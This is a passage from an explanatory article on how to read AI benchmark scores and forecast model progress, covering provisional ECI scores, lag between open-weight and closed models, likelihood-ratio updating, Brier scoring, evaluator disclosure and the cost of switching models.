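The long series gives nearly the same result with or without the newest model. The short series suggests that progress has sped up, but an ordinary error in one score could remove or double the apparent acceleration. Leaving out the newest model isn't always more cautious, since in the short series it makes the acceleration look larger.

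A revision can also change which models are in the series. In an earlier copy of Epoch AI's table, GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.3 points and Claude Fable 5 had 161.0, so Fable 5 had not set a record. By September, Fable 5 led by 162.5 to 161.7 and became the thirteenth model in the series. Because the series includes only models that set a record, a model whose score is too high is more likely to enter it than one whose score is too low.

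Forecasters can treat every score as provisional for its first 90 days. At each update, they should download the whole table again, because old scores change too. They can then fit the trend line with and without the provisional scores and publish both slopes. If a claim of faster progress depends on the provisional scores, they should hold it until the next update.

Comparing a launch score with the trend's prediction interval is a useful second check. Epoch AI's trend, fitted to data from before GPT-6 Astra's launch, predicted 165.3 points for 3 September, the day Astra came out, with a 90% range of 162.0 to 170.8 for a model setting a new record. Astra's score of 166 was a record, but it was within a point of the prediction, so it was no evidence that progress had sped up. The same trend predicts 169.9 for the end of 2026, with a range of 166.2 to 176.3.

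### Measuring the distance between groups

The table gives several measures of how far Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, was behind closed American ones at its release in July 2026. The first three use Epoch's September data:

| Measure | Distance |
|---|---|
| ECI points behind the best model | 5.2 points |
| Time since a closed model first reached its ECI score | 4.4 months |
| Age of the newest higher-scoring model whose ECI interval overlaps its own | 1 week |
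| Time behind on the Intelligence Index, estimated by scaling01 | About 1.5 months |

A headline writer could accurately report any of these. The second measure also changed as results came in. The blogger scaling01's preliminary ECI estimate for Kimi K3 was 155.5, which would have put the model 5.3 months behind. Epoch AI's figure was 157.3 by September, so the first estimate had overstated the lag by almost a month.

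On 23 November, IT之家 listed Kimi K3 as the highest-ranked Chinese model on the vote-based text leaderboard, in 22nd place and 39 points behind the leader. A 39-point gap means that voters would prefer the leader's answer in only about 56% of comparisons, so the gap is narrower than the rank suggests.

Comparing countries is different from comparing open and closed models, even though the same model often represents both China and open-weight models. Before Kimi K3 came out, the best Chinese model in Epoch AI's table was Qwen3.7-Max, which Alibaba had not released for download, while the best open-weight model was GLM-5.2. The two were only half a point apart, but a closed Chinese model with a large lead over open-weight models would shorten China's lag without changing the open-weight lag.

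Measuring a trend requires the same tests and the same definition at every date, because mixing measures can create a trend that isn't there. Epoch AI reported that open-weight models were about three months behind in October 2025, four months in May 2026 and about seven in September 2026. The September figure comes from a test of furniture assembly, so these figures don't establish that the lag more than doubled in a year.

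A forecast that extends a trend needs a reason to expect the trend to continue. Doubleword's partly joking post *Prediction* (2026) drew a straight line through the shrinking gap between open-weight and closed models on the Intelligence Index and found that it would reach zero around 3 December 2026. After that date, the same line would put open-weight models ahead by a growing margin. Epoch's October estimate that open-weight models lag by 6–7 months on cyber tasks can't confirm or refute a forecast about the Intelligence Index, but it gives no sign that the gap has closed in general.

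### When to update an estimate

After a launch, a reader can revise an estimate at set times instead of reacting to every new result. Each piece of evidence should count according to how much more likely it would be if the new model really were better:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the model is better / chance of the evidence if it is not)

The ratio in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. The last two columns below give an invented example in which a reader estimates the chance that a new model is better at programming than a named rival.

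| Time | Evidence to look for | What to conclude | Likelihood ratio | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Developer's table, first independent index | Which older models it resembles, after shrinking the lead | – | 60% |
| 2 weeks | First arena rating, tests of both models in one harness | Whether the setup explains the first result | 1.2 | 64% |
| 1 month | Held-out tests, government evaluations | Whether the lead extends to unfamiliar tasks | 4 | 88% |
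| 3 months | Settled arena rating, refitted indices, own blind trial | Final verdict for the record | 0.5 | 78% |

Held-out tests of the relevant skill should usually change the estimate most. In the example, the new model wins such a test by more than the margin of error, and the reader judges that result four times as likely if the model is really better than if it is not. The arena rating at two weeks has a wide margin of error and measures something other than the relevant skill, so it should hardly change the estimate. A second article about the launch-day index score contains no new evidence, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should not change the estimate at all.

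Changes in arena rank deserve little weight. Between IT之家's list of 16 November and the next one, Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 24th to 29th by losing three points. Claude Fable 5.1 entered in third place in September with 1504 points, one point behind the older Claude Opus 4.6. By 22 November it was ninth, but it had lost at most three points, and Opus 4.6 had lost two. Fable 5.1's first rating was a good guide to its later one, and most of its fall in rank came from new competitors.

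### Keeping score

A forecast is easy to misremember after the result is known. The reader should write down on day one what they expect, how likely they think it is and when they will check. The *Brier score* then measures the error:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a reader had estimated the chances that four models released in September 2026 would be in the text leaderboard's top ten on 22 November. The probabilities are invented, but the ranks are real:

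| Model | Probability | Rank on 22 November | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 80% | 9 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70% | 5 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 40% | 12 | 0 | 0.16 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60% | Below 15 | 0 | 0.36 |

The average error is 0.16, which is better than a coin toss. Astra accounts for more than half of the total error. If it had finished tenth, the average would have been 0.11, so four forecasts are far too few to show skill. After a few dozen forecasts, the reader can also check whether events they called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time.

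Probabilities for several rank thresholds describe an expected rank better than a probability for just one. For Fable 5.1, the reader might have given 25% for the top three, 80% for the top ten and 95% for the top twenty. The model placed ninth, so the squared errors would have been 0.0625, 0.04 and 0.0025, an average of 0.035. It is also useful to forecast whether the new model will outrank a named older one, because models added later don't affect the result. A forecast that Fable 5.1 would outrank Opus 4.6 would have been wrong, since Opus 4.6 was one place higher.

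The same method will apply to the LiveBench contract. If Anthropic leads on 31 December, the traders' 60% will score 0.16 and the panel's 35% will score 0.42. If another company leads, the scores will be 0.36 and 0.12. One result won't show which group forecasts better, but a series of such contracts could.

### What evaluators should publish

Forecasters can do these calculations only if evaluators describe their scores fully. A short list beside each score would be enough:

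| Item | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Index version | Version number and the date of the score |
| Harness | Name and version, with its limits on tokens, time and memory |
| Reasoning effort | The setting behind each result, including the rivals' |
| Number of runs | How many, with their average and spread as well as the best |
| Money and access | Who paid for the tests, who supplied early access and on what conditions |
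| Held-out tests | Their share of the total weight, and whether any developer has seen the tasks |
| Provisional status | Which results are missing and when the next check is due |
| Log of changes | Old score, new score, date and reason |

Such a list next to GPT-6 Astra's launch score on the Intelligence Index would have shown that the score came mostly from public tests. The log would have recorded the new version of the index a day later.

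A result can be correct even if the developer paid for the evaluation or gave the evaluator early access. Evaluators often can't publish on launch day without early access, and somebody has to pay for the runs. But a developer can choose which evaluators get access, and an evaluator who hopes to get it again has a reason to be lenient. Disclosing payment and early access lets readers look for a result from an evaluator without that reason. A log of changes to published scores would prevent disputes like the one over OpenAI's unexplained changes to its launch table, and keeping one takes almost no effort.

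### The cost of waiting

Many readers use launch-week scores to choose a model that same week, so advice to wait three months doesn't suit them. By the time the evidence is complete, the choice may no longer matter.

The cost of relying on launch-week scores depends on how easily a team can reverse its decision. Suppose a new model has a 70% chance of being better than the team's current one. Switching would save the team $100 a week if the new model is better and cost the team $100 a week if it is worse. After a month, the team will have enough evidence to tell which is true, and after twelve weeks another model will replace both.

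| Plan | Expected gain | If each switch costs $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Switch now and stay | $480 | −$20 |
| Wait four weeks, then switch only if it is better | $560 | $210 |
| Switch now, then switch back after four weeks if it is worse | $720 | $70 |

If switching is free, the team should switch immediately and review the decision after a month. Waiting is better if each switch costs more than about $267, because a team that switches by mistake pays again to switch back. A person who picks a chatbot from a menu can act on a launch score, while a company that must rewrite its software or retrain its staff should wait for the held-out tests.

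If evaluators publish nothing for a month, readers will rely on the developer's table during the weeks when most of them decide. An early result, like the British and American assessment of Kimi K3's hacking skills, is useful as long as the evaluator labels it provisional, gives a date for the full assessment and then publishes that even if few people are still paying attention.
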